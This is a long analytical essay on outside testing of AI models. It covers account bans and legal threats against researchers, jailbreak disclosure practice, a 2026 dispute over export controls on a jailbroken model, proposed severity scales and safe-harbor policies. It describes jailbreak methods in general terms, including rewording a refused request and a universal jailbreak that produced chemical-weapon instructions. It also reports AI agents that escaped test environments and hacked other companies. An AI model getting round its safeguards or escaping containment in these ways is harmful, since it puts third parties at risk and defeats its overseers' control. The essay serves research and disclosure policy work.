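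Facebook said an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission required it to protect users' privacy. Samuel Levine, an official at the commission, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the agreement did not forbid good-faith research in the public interest, and Facebook conceded that the agreement had not required the bans. This is the best-documented case here because the demand, the bans and Levine's letter are all on record.

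AI providers now cite distillation the way Facebook cited privacy. Both problems are real, but a company can use either to justify excluding a researcher who isn't causing it. The regulator's letter mattered because Facebook had invoked that regulator's authority. An evaluator whom a provider mistakes for a distiller has no equivalent authority to ask.

AI providers also have more control over what researchers can see than Facebook did. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* points out that people can often see social media posts without the platform's help, while a chatbot's replies are visible only to the user who asked for them. Volunteers could still collect ads after Facebook banned Edelson, but an evaluator without an account can't collect a chatbot's replies.

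### Newer cases

Many of the complaints from 2025 and 2026 come from people who used a model as a tool for other security work. The clearest example is the researcher log4j, whose account OpenAI closed after he studied his television. In *How an erroneous ban led me to discover a thriving ecosystem*, a security worker who writes as chasepd says Anthropic banned him from its apps and API and blocked his phone number so that he couldn't register again. He believes ordinary security tasks triggered the ban. His report is detailed, but it is one person's description of a decision Anthropic had not explained to him.

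Forkast reports that a team investigating a security breach switched to a Chinese open model because commercial models couldn't distinguish its investigation from an attack. It also cites a February 2026 CSO Online report that authorized testers had lost access. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* makes a similar complaint. These accounts suggest that providers often misjudge security work, but they don't show how providers treat people who audit the models themselves.

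In June 2026 the US government put pressure on a well-known security researcher. Amazon had raised concerns about the security of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic asked the researcher to help assess them. The administration then portrayed the researcher as a "radical Democrat", according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Axios adds that the researcher had helped the Defense Department create its bug bounty program.

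The administration also restricted access to both models. According to OODA Loop, it did so at least partly because of a report that people could bypass the models' safeguards. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the administration to reverse the restrictions.

The provider had invited this researcher's work, and nobody banned or sued the researcher. But if a jailbreak report can lead the government to restrict a model, testers may worry about what officials will do with their findings, and companies may be less willing to let them publish. A political attack on someone who assesses such a report gives others another reason to decline that work.

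### Probing that providers tolerated

In November 2025 a user named Richard Weiss recovered a long text from Claude Opus 4.5 that described the character and values Anthropic wanted the model to have. He compared many of the model's outputs and kept the wording that recurred. Recovering training material this way is arguably reverse engineering, which Anthropic's terms forbid. Anthropic could have said nothing, which would have left readers unsure whether the model had invented the text.

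Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, confirmed within days that the text was based on a real document used in training. She said that the recovered versions were mostly faithful, though not always accurate, and that the company planned to release the document. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. It appears to have taken no action against Weiss.

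This is good evidence that a provider can accept unrequested probing, but it was an easy case because the document described how Anthropic hoped Claude would behave, and the company already meant to publish it. It would have been a harder test if a user had recovered instructions to hide a safety problem.

Anthropic distinguished evaluation from competing use more explicitly in August 2025, when it cut off its main rival, OpenAI, from Claude. It accused OpenAI's staff of breaking its terms by using its coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. But it told *Wired* that OpenAI could keep API access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, which it called standard practice in the industry. Anthropic knew who the customer was, though, and it had strong reasons to keep the arrangement mutual because it tests OpenAI's models too, whereas a graduate student can't offer a provider anything similar.

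Providers that tolerate outside probing usually don't announce it. The Copyright Office lists several published studies that tried jailbreaks on ChatGPT, Claude 2 or Google's Bard without reporting any trouble. Providers' terms forbade much of this work, but the providers either didn't notice or didn't mind. The list is probably too encouraging, because researchers who lose access halfway through are less likely to publish.

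### What a ban, a warning or a lawsuit costs

A ban takes effect immediately and costs the provider almost nothing. Southen lost his subscription fees, and Boucher lost access to images he had made for other projects. For academics, the greater loss may be other research that depends on the same account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* argues that this risk alone may dissuade people from testing for flaws.

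Bans can also affect people who did nothing to prompt them. In March 2024 Midjourney banned every employee of its rival Stability AI because it suspected one of them of collecting prompts and images in bulk, according to Holwerda, a writer at the technology site OSNews. Bulk collection is a better reason for a ban than publishing a few film stills, but Midjourney banned the whole company for it. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* reports that a whole business can lose access to Claude. If a provider did this to a university, one student's jailbreaks could interrupt the work of colleagues who had no part in the study.

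A researcher who receives a warning still has access but faces a difficult decision about whether to keep testing. A warning also has less legal effect than a ban. In its emails about o1, OpenAI threatened to withdraw permission but had not yet done so, so a recipient who kept testing was in a safer position under hacking law than Boucher would have been with a second Midjourney account. Few users who receive such an email are likely to know this.

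A lawsuit can harm a researcher far more than losing an account, even if the researcher wins. OpenEvidence sued over prompts, but the defendant was a competitor, Pathway Medical, not an independent evaluator. Researchers who asked the Copyright Office for an exemption in 2024 probably had no lawsuit against an AI evaluator to cite. Citing one would have helped their case, but their memorandum instead argues that the Office had granted earlier exemptions without requiring lawsuits or cease-and-desist letters. No lawsuit against an AI evaluator appears to have become public since.

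Technology companies have sued researchers in other fields, however. In 2023 X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had collected posts and reported on hate speech. In March 2024, after months of litigation, a federal judge dismissed the case and found that X was trying to punish the group for its speech. Evaluators of language models can't assume that providers will never sue them.

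### How many researchers give up?

More than 350 AI researchers and professionals signed a 2024 open letter warning that fear of bans and legal action was discouraging independent testing. The Hacking Policy Council and the Joint Academic Researchers offered the letter to the Copyright Office as evidence of a widespread chilling effect. The number of signatures shows that the worry was common, but not how many signatories had abandoned a study, because the letter didn't ask them to describe their own work.

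*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* describes how deterrence might work. Some researchers wait to see what happens to the first person who tests a new kind of flaw. Others choose milder attacks or share sensitive results only with close contacts. These observations are plausible, but they come from informal discussions among the paper's 23 authors and their colleagues, with no count of how many people reported each one.

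The paper also says that companies have suspended researchers' accounts without warning or appeal. Its only source is the article by Marcus and Southen, and Southen also co-wrote the paper. The Joint Academic Researchers then cited the same bans as an example in a filing to the Copyright Office. Southen's case is real, but a reader who sees it in the article, the paper and the filing could easily mistake it for several cases.

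In *Masterkey*, a 2024 study of jailbreaks, Gelei Deng and colleagues left Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, out of their main experiment, partly because repeated failed jailbreaks led to account suspension. They ran only a small test on it instead. But they tested chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google without reporting any incidents, which is evidence that much of this research goes ahead.

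The Copyright Office accepted *Masterkey* and Southen's bans as some evidence that account controls hinder research, but it found no study that anyone had dropped because of section 1201 and recommended against the exemption. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency that advises the Office, gave more weight to researchers' accounts of their fears and supported an exemption. Both positions are reasonable, because the Office had to decide whether one law caused the harm, and a frightened researcher may not know or care which law applies. Suzy Wilson, the Office's general counsel, said the decision was "not a statement by us regarding the underlying policy", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

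Surveys in related fields have measured deterrence more directly. In a 2016 NTIA survey of people who look for software flaws, 60% said the threat of legal action might stop them from working with a company to disclose a flaw. A 2023 survey by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research asked 167 people who study social media about changes at X. They reported canceling, pausing or changing more than 100 studies, and most feared a lawsuit. But X had recently ended free access to its data, so the price of access probably disrupted many of those studies.

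Nobody appears to have published a comparable survey of people who test language models. The evidence that bans and legal threats deter them consists of testimony, a few documented cases and the small experiment on Ernie. A useful survey would have to reach people like Boucher, who have stopped testing and no longer have results to publish.

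## When knowledge of a model's behavior can be misused

Providers have a good reason to restrict outside tests, because the results can help people misuse the model. Suppose an auditor finds that a model refuses 98% of requests for help making a dangerous chemical when they are in English, but only 70% when they are in another language. The provider can use this result to find where its safety training is weak, but an abuser who sees it also learns which language to use. If every reply that isn't a refusal is useful to him, he needs an average of 50 attempts to get one in English (1 / 0.02), but only about 3.3 in the other language (1 / 0.3).

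How much the auditor has helped the abuser depends on how hard the gap was to find. He could probably have found this one by sending ten requests in each of ten languages, so the audit saved him about 100 queries. But if a failure occurs once in 10,000 replies, he might lose his account before he came across it, and a published example would show it to him immediately. The provider is also unlikely to find such a failure alone, so the reports that help providers most tend to be the most useful to abusers too.

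### Jailbreaks and software flaws

Security researchers and software companies fought for years over publishing flaws before settling on telling the company first and the public later. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) proposes that AI companies adopt the same practice. Jailbreaks resemble software flaws in some ways, but they are harder to remove, can spread to unrelated products, and are easier for readers to copy.

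A programmer can often remove a software flaw by changing a few lines of code, after which the old attack fails on every updated copy. A provider usually responds to a jailbreak by retraining the model or a safeguard classifier, which only makes the attack fail more often. In June 2026 Anthropic trained a new classifier against one jailbreak of Fable 5, and it says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. At a block rate of exactly 99%, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). According to Anthropic, the few replies that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker, and repeated attempts from one account are easy to notice. Unlike most software companies, the provider of a closed model also controls the computers that run it, so a fix reaches every customer at once.

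A software flaw affects the products that contain the faulty code, but a jailbreak can work on models from different companies, presumably because those companies train on similar text in similar ways. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* describes attacks on small open models that also worked on leading commercial systems. A jailbreak can also keep working after a company upgrades its model. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI reports that a public jailbreak for DeepSeek's previous model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

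Some models resist attacks much better than others. FAR.AI attacked four models under identical conditions in July 2026. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each but did not break those of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

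A published jailbreak is also easier to copy than a published software flaw. A software company can announce which component is faulty and which version fixes it, and an attacker still needs some skill to work out the attack. Anyone can paste a jailbreak into a chat window and reword it for the next model. Even a general description may be enough for a determined reader, since FAR.AI found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. If a researcher also publishes the model's replies, readers get the dangerous answers themselves, and a large enough set of replies can be used to train a copy of the model.

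### Eighteen days of export controls

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of organizations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's cyber defense program. Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 and found that it would identify security flaws in software despite its safeguards. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

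Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's leading models, not just Anthropic's.

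The administration told Anthropic on June 12 to fix the problem or withdraw the models. Shortly after 5 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter requiring government approval before any foreign national could use either model. US export rules treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including some Anthropic employees. The company could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, and by 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone.

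On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organizations. It lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic had trained the new classifier, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### How dangerous was the finding?

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, defended the order. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Other officials called the order a last resort after hours of talks, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model* (Nolan, 2026). A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had received 90 minutes' notice and no earlier warning.

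The administration's best argument was that the model underneath Fable 5 had greater hacking ability than anything else on the market. A small gap in safeguards is more worrying when the model has more dangerous abilities, even if the first people to get through found nothing remarkable. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the government published neither its order nor its reasons at the time. Officials also reportedly suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Nolan notes that their evidence was unclear, and that Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

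In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic argued that one narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for withdrawing a widely used product. It said that applying this standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases, since no provider can prevent every jailbreak. It later reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack.

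Anthropic called the behavior routine defensive work. That is a little hard to reconcile with the list of permitted and blocked uses it published after Fable 5's return, in which exploit development is a "high-risk" activity that the classifiers are meant to block. Code that demonstrates one flaw is a mild example of exploit development, and Anthropic has strong evidence that other models could write it, but the administration was right that a safeguard had failed.

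Amazon has said the least about its actions. A spokesperson said governments often ask the company for advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. It is unclear whether Amazon tested Fable 5 on its own initiative or at the government's request, and whether Jassy expected his remarks to lead to export controls. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little financial reason to exaggerate the problem. It also followed normal security practice by telling the provider first.

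Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, to assess Amazon's findings, and the administration then called her a "radical Democrat". She wrote in Luta's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read the findings. By her account, Amazon's team used some code with publicly known flaws and some with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused a direct request to review the code but helped when the team asked differently. The team had to do several further steps by hand.

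Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work: finding flaws, fixing them and testing the fixes. An attacker could use the same list of flaws, but she thought defenders gained more from it. She told *The Atlantic*, in an interview quoted by Willison (2026), that Anthropic was not paying her. She also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior, and that any attempt would weaken the model for defense. The second part of her prediction held up better than the first, because Anthropic did block the technique, but doing so also interfered with harmless coding requests.

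On June 14, Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, addressed an open letter, "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections," to Lutnick and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, according to SC Media. Nearly 150 security leaders eventually signed it. They argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, other Claude models and the Chinese model Kimi could do the same work, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Stamos added that only the Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks.

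The signatures show how much security professionals valued the model. They are weaker evidence about Amazon's finding because, as Moussouris wrote, her fellow signatories had not yet read it.

### A scale for jailbreaks

The two sides had no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak was. Security teams rate software flaws on a common scale, and Anthropic began drafting an equivalent for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informational, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. Anthropic proposes four criteria:

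- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or tasks the same technique works on
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique

Adding the four scores gives a provisional level. Reviewers can raise it, for instance if no fix is likely soon, but cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Amazon's finding would presumably be rated CJS-0 if Anthropic is right that other models could do the same.

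The capability score depends on the date. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell before any other tool could would have been rated severe. The same jailbreak today would be rated CJS-0, because every security scanner detects the flaw. This is a sensible way to measure what one jailbreak adds, but if a company released a very capable model with hardly any safeguards, jailbreaks of other companies' models would be rated less severe even though attackers would be better off.

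Discoverability also depends on whether the researcher publishes. A technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero and a public one gets the full score, so publishing a finding raises its severity rating. That is reasonable as a measure of danger, but a provider could use the higher rating to portray publication as irresponsible, even if it had ignored a private report for months.

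Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale but don't want companies to grade reports about their own models without oversight, because a company that advertises its safeguards has a reason to rate failures as minor. They suggest letting researchers appeal to an independent expert. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system. According to Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (2026), the system grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which are all close to criteria in Anthropic's draft.

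### What to disclose, and when

A researcher who finds a serious jailbreak has four main options.

| Option | What outsiders can verify | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Private report | Nothing, unless the provider agrees | The provider ignores the flaw, or other providers never hear of it |
| Delayed publication | The whole finding, after the delay | The delay ends before the provider has a good fix |
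| Results without prompts | The claimed failure rate, but not how to reproduce it | Abusers learn which models or topics to try |
| Full release | The whole finding at once | Abusers can use the technique immediately |

A private report keeps the technique away from abusers, but leaves the fix to the provider. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI, then called xAI. He included screenshots of the model's replies, among them partly redacted instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response. The company may have fixed the flaw anyway, but he had no way of knowing. Even Gleave, whose organization FAR.AI tests models for many developers before release, says the companies dispute how severe its findings are and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

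Companies that take private reports may also forbid researchers from ever discussing them. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and both require nondisclosure agreements. Anthropic's covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that these agreements leave it unclear whether a researcher may warn another provider whose model has the same weakness. This is a serious drawback because jailbreaks often work on more than one model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting companies keep full prompts and harmful replies secret, but allowing researchers to describe their work in general terms once the jailbreak is fixed or a set time has passed.

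Delayed publication suits jailbreaks less well than software flaws because there may be no complete fix to wait for. Google argues that fixing jailbreaks takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods let a provider block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic's response to Amazon supports them, since Anthropic had a new classifier within three weeks, though few reports put a company under that much pressure. The public DeepSeek jailbreak, however, still worked after DeepSeek released an entirely new model. Providers do not appear to publish how long their fixes take, so a researcher who chooses a 90-day delay is mostly guessing.

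Results can do harm even when the prompts are withheld. Both customers and abusers can use FAR.AI's $300 figure to see which models have weak safeguards. Withholding the prompts also prevents anyone who doubts a result from repeating the test. One compromise is to show the prompts to a few trusted experts, but the Fable 5 dispute shows how easily this can fail. Apparently only one outside expert had read Amazon's findings, and once the administration had attacked her politics, everyone else had to decide whom to believe.

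Full release makes most sense when a technique gives attackers nothing new. Moussouris described Amazon's method publicly while the export controls were still in force, which seems reasonable if widely available models could already do the same work. Publicly describing an unfixed jailbreak for biological weapons would be very hard to defend. Overly strict private reporting channels can still encourage full release, because many people who refuse to sign a nondisclosure agreement post their jailbreaks on X instead.

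### Does dual use make probing an attack?

The risk that knowledge of a model's behavior will help abusers comes mainly from findings that reach them. It is a better reason to limit what researchers publish, or who can use a model, than to limit testing by treating all unapproved probing as an attack. A flaw exists whether or not an auditor finds it, and a ban on testing, like the broad clauses in providers' terms, would mostly deter people who obey rules.

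The government's order restricted access to Fable 5, not research on it. In a letter to Lutnick, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) described the order as a license requirement on the model's "public distribution". Nobody appears to have punished Amazon for its tests. But while Fable 5 was offline, independent evaluators with ordinary accounts could not study it to check whether Amazon's finding was as serious as the administration believed.

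How much secrecy is justified depends on what defenders can do with the information. Anthropic prohibits uses such as writing ransomware because they help attackers far more than defenders, but it tries to allow fixing known software flaws. Defenders can patch a program once they know its flaw, but they can do much less with a recipe for a nerve agent, so there is a stronger case for withholding a jailbreak that reveals one.

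What abusers can get elsewhere also matters. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) report in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* that the leading open model gave forbidden help on 44% of 1,849 requests for cyber misuse, while every leading closed model stayed below 16%. Someone who wants such help may not need to jailbreak Claude, though an open model is a poor substitute if only the strongest closed models have the ability they want. The same article treats refusing a legitimate request as a failure, since most people who ask for security help are defenders. Testing for that failure requires sending harmless requests that look dangerous.

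A good objection to this defense of testing is that a test can itself produce dangerous output. Barton-Cooper's jailbreak gave him instructions for a chemical weapon even though he only wanted to report the flaw. If a tester's laptop were stolen or a colleague carelessly shared a dataset, such material could get out without anyone deciding to publish it.

Tests of AI agents can do harm more directly, because agents can act on other computers. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts open models. According to CyberScoop, the escapes happened during tests of hacking ability with the guardrails off, not during safety testing.

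These risks justify rules about how people test. A tester can stop once the model has clearly begun to comply, redact the model's output, and keep agents off the internet. The risks do not make a researcher's question an attack, and banning outside testers would not have prevented escapes from the companies' own laboratories. An auditor who only collects text cannot cause such a break-in, but one who jailbreaks an agent with internet access could. After the Hugging Face attack, Moussouris wrote that the only barrier between the model and the internet had been one vulnerable piece of software. She wants AI companies and government evaluators to be able to contain and monitor their agents, and to warn anyone affected when one escapes. An outside tester who runs agents with hacking abilities needs the same precautions.

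## Company safe harbors and approved access

A provider can let outsiders test its models by promising not to punish anyone who follows published rules, or by approving testers one at a time. Much of the debate about such promises goes back to March 2024, when Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT, and 22 co-authors published *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. They asked providers to promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith (a legal safe harbor) and not to suspend or restrict those researchers' accounts (a technical safe harbor).

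### The 2024 proposal

Longpre's group compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Cohere, Inflection and Midjourney. Several promised not to sue people who looked for ordinary security flaws, such as a way into another user's account. These promises generally did not cover safety flaws, such as a model that writes hate speech on request. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. The group found an appeals process for enforcement decisions only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

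"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports that its co-authors knew of accounts suspended during public interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. It describes only Reid Southen's bans at Midjourney and withholds most other details to protect the researchers' anonymity. That is a fair reason, but without those details nobody else can check whether the other suspensions were mistakes.

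Under the group's model wording for a legal safe harbor, a company would treat good-faith research as authorized access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and make no claim under section 1201. It would also waive any of its terms that forbid the research, such as a ban on jailbreaks. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the work was in good faith. The group's most important condition was that the company must not be the only judge of good faith, because it could otherwise threaten researchers whose reports embarrassed it.

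A company can waive only its own rights. If a tester gets an image model to produce child sexual abuse material, the tester may have committed a crime whatever the company promised. The group wanted governments to deal with such cases separately.

The technical safe harbor is meant for people like Southen, who lost his accounts but was never sued, so a legal safe harbor would have done little for him. Under it, the company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research, offer a transparent appeal, and reinstate accounts it had penalized wrongly. It would also promise not to restrict research merely because the results might hurt its interests.

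In return, researchers would have to test only the systems the policy covers, avoid disrupting the service, and promptly report what they found. They would have to keep details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for as long as publishing them would break the law. A tester who came across other people's data would have to stop, report it, and delete every copy.

Longpre and several co-authors launched their open letter in a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organization at Columbia University. More than 350 people signed it, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) later cited it in support of protecting outside evaluators. Before publication, OpenAI read a draft and extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre's group found the scope unclear. Cohere already permitted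 stress tests and adversarial attacks, but without promising not to sue. In February 2025, Stanford HAI still found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection.

### Who decides that a researcher qualifies

The 2024 group proposed letting providers choose when to decide who counts as a good-faith researcher. One option was to have universities, nonprofits or a government program vet researchers in advance. Each of these partners would receive its own API keys, approve its own researchers and answer for any misuse the provider traced to those keys. The group proposed that the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US program that shares computing and AI credits with researchers, help choose the partners. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for independent research on its social media data.

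The group also proposed letting researchers start without approval, with a review of their conduct if the provider suspended them. It offered this alternative mainly for companies unwilling to share control over who gets access.

Advance vetting suits a university laboratory that plans a large study and can't risk an interruption. It works poorly for people like Southen and Tim Boucher, artists who noticed a flaw while using the product and had no institution to vouch for them. They would have needed the appeal. A provider could offer both vetting and appeals, but vetting by outsiders protects critics only if the provider doesn't choose all the outsiders. The group acknowledged that companies might select very few partners or leave out the more critical ones.

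### When one flaw affects several providers

Researchers who have been promised they won't be punished still need to know where to send what they find. "In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough", a 2025 paper by 34 authors, addresses that problem. Two of the 34, Longpre and Appel (2025), summarized it in the blog post *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. They wrote that researchers often don't report flaws at all, or tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several.

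The paper's remedy begins with a standard report in which the researcher names the model, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and identifies the policy it violates. If the flaw is a kind of bad output, the researcher should also report how often it appears across relevant prompts. Measuring that frequency is good scientific practice, but it requires the kind of traffic that gets accounts flagged, so a reporting standard works much better alongside a technical safe harbor.

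Longpre and Appel also want every provider to run a disclosure program that covers safety and trustworthiness as well as security. People should be able to report flaws anonymously and keep talking to the company while it works on them. The company would commit to taking no legal action without evidence that the researcher broke the program's rules. This is a useful addition to the 2024 wording, because disliking a report would not be grounds for legal action.

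A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to all affected companies and set the publication date for sensitive flaws. It could be especially helpful with jailbreaks, but it would also hold a collection of unfixed ones, so it would need very good security.

Nobody appears to have built the center yet, but some of the same people have built a reporting form. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first surveyed 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, only three of which accepted anonymous reports. The forms ranged from seven fields, for OpenAI's security bounty, to 53, for MITRE ATLAS. Researchers often had to fill in several forms to warn everyone affected, and the team found little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors.

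Someone can file a report with the new form by filling in as few as six fields, then send it to several developers, security agencies and incident databases at once. The service doesn't store the report by default. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all advised on the design, which makes it more likely that someone will read the reports. The researchers have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes, and using it provides no legal protection.

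### What companies promise in late 2026

The broadest published wording comes from HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies. In January 2026, it launched a safe harbor for AI research that its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). Ilona Cohen, its chief legal and policy officer, explained why in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. She said the Justice Department's 2022 promise about security research had reassured researchers but did not necessarily apply to all AI research.

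The table compares the 2024 proposal with HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* and Anthropic's bug bounty policy, dated May 7, 2026.

| Question | 2024 proposal | HackerOne's AI statement | Anthropic's bug bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover safety flaws? | Yes, including any output the usage policy forbids | Yes, including any "unintended outcome" | No |
| Does it bar lawsuits? | Yes | Yes, and the company will not report the researcher | Yes, for security research |
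| Does it protect accounts? | Yes, through reasonable efforts and appeals | No explicit promise | No explicit promise |
| When may researchers publish? | After an agreed period, usually 90 days | Not addressed | After written confirmation from Anthropic |
| May they train a model on the answers? | Not addressed | Not addressed, but duplicating a system to compete may be bad faith | No: testers may not keep data they collect |
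| Who judges good faith? | Not the company alone | Not the company alone, under HackerOne's guidance | Anthropic alone |

HackerOne's definition would cover the study of biased medical advice that fits poorly under the Justice Department's policy, because it doesn't require the researcher to be looking for a security flaw. HackerOne's statement gives weaker protection against bans. A company that adopts it exempts researchers from conflicting terms "on a limited basis". A suspended researcher could reasonably argue that the company shouldn't enforce a term it waived, but the statement doesn't promise to restore the account.

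The small model in the university's study of inherited habits is not a competing product, so HackerOne's statement might protect the people who trained it. They would still have to show that they used their results primarily to make the AI system, or its users, safer or more secure. That is easy if the study tests whether flattery spreads between models, but harder if it tests how well distillation works.

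According to HackerOne, new bounty programs get its older safe harbor for security research by default but must opt in to its AI safe harbor. Opting in doesn't change what a program accepts. A company could therefore display the AI safe harbor's badge while its bounty still excluded jailbreaks, and a researcher would have to ask which applied.

Anthropic is a HackerOne customer, but HackerOne's record of the May policy doesn't mark the program as covered by the AI safe harbor. An older Anthropic program, now closed, was covered by the security version. Under the current policy, Anthropic generally presumes good faith if researchers follow its guidelines, and it promises never to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other companies. That promise is less restrictive than the nondisclosure agreements Anthropic requires for weapons-related jailbreaks.

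Other rules in the policy show that Anthropic wrote it for people testing servers. Testers are supposed to avoid tools that generate a lot of traffic and not keep any data they collect. These rules make sense for someone who has broken into a database, but an evaluator who has to collect 9,600 replies and count the refusals can't follow them. Adding jailbreaks to the bounty's scope would therefore not be enough.

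OpenAI's position is less clear. In the disclosure policy on its website, OpenAI welcomes hackers who act in good faith but does not promise not to sue them, and it refers them to its bug bounty for detailed rules. In 2023 it excluded model safety problems from that bounty because, as TechTarget quoted it, they are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". OpenAI now has a separate Safety Bug Bounty but excludes jailbreaks from that too, apart from occasional private campaigns on subjects such as biological risks.

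The Safety Bug Bounty covers ways to evade a ban and replies that reveal proprietary information about the model's reasoning, according to Infosecurity Magazine. But OpenAI's November usage policy forbids customers to extract protected reasoning by getting around safeguards. A tester who stumbles on leaked reasoning can probably report it safely, while one who went looking for it has to hope that the bounty overrides the policy. The ban on "unsolicited safety testing" is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 2024 promise to protect academic research on model safety. If that promise still applies, OpenAI should say so in the usage policy, where researchers would look.

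Longpre and colleagues found that Google's reward program accepts reports of three of the four kinds of prompt attack Google defines, and sends reports about forbidden content to other channels. None of these three companies clearly promises ordinary customers that they won't lose their accounts for jailbreaking a model for a safety study.

### Evaluators and researchers whom the provider selects

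Contracted evaluators can often learn things about a model that researchers relying on a safe harbor cannot. A safe harbor lets researchers use the same product as everyone else without punishment, while an evaluator working with the provider may get a different version. OpenAI (2026) described giving outside testing partners custom versions with lowered safeguards so they could measure a model's underlying hacking ability. This avoids the problem outsiders had with Fable 5, whose cybersecurity scores mostly reflected its classifiers and a substitute model.

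Lowering safeguards also creates risks that a text-only audit doesn't have. The same August 4 announcement disclosed that two of the partners had found models acting outside the intended boundaries of their tests. Evaluators who work with lowered safeguards need secure facilities and staff to monitor the model, which few university groups can afford.

Longpre and Appel place contracted evaluators between a provider's staff and independent researchers. They call contracted work "second-party" evaluation and reserve "third-party" for people with no contract with the provider. A contracted evaluator may know far more about the model than an independent one, but it needs the provider to invite it back. The AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard for evaluators, AEF-1. Whatever standard an evaluator adopts, readers of its report should be able to find out who paid for the work, who chose the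 questions and whether the provider could block publication.

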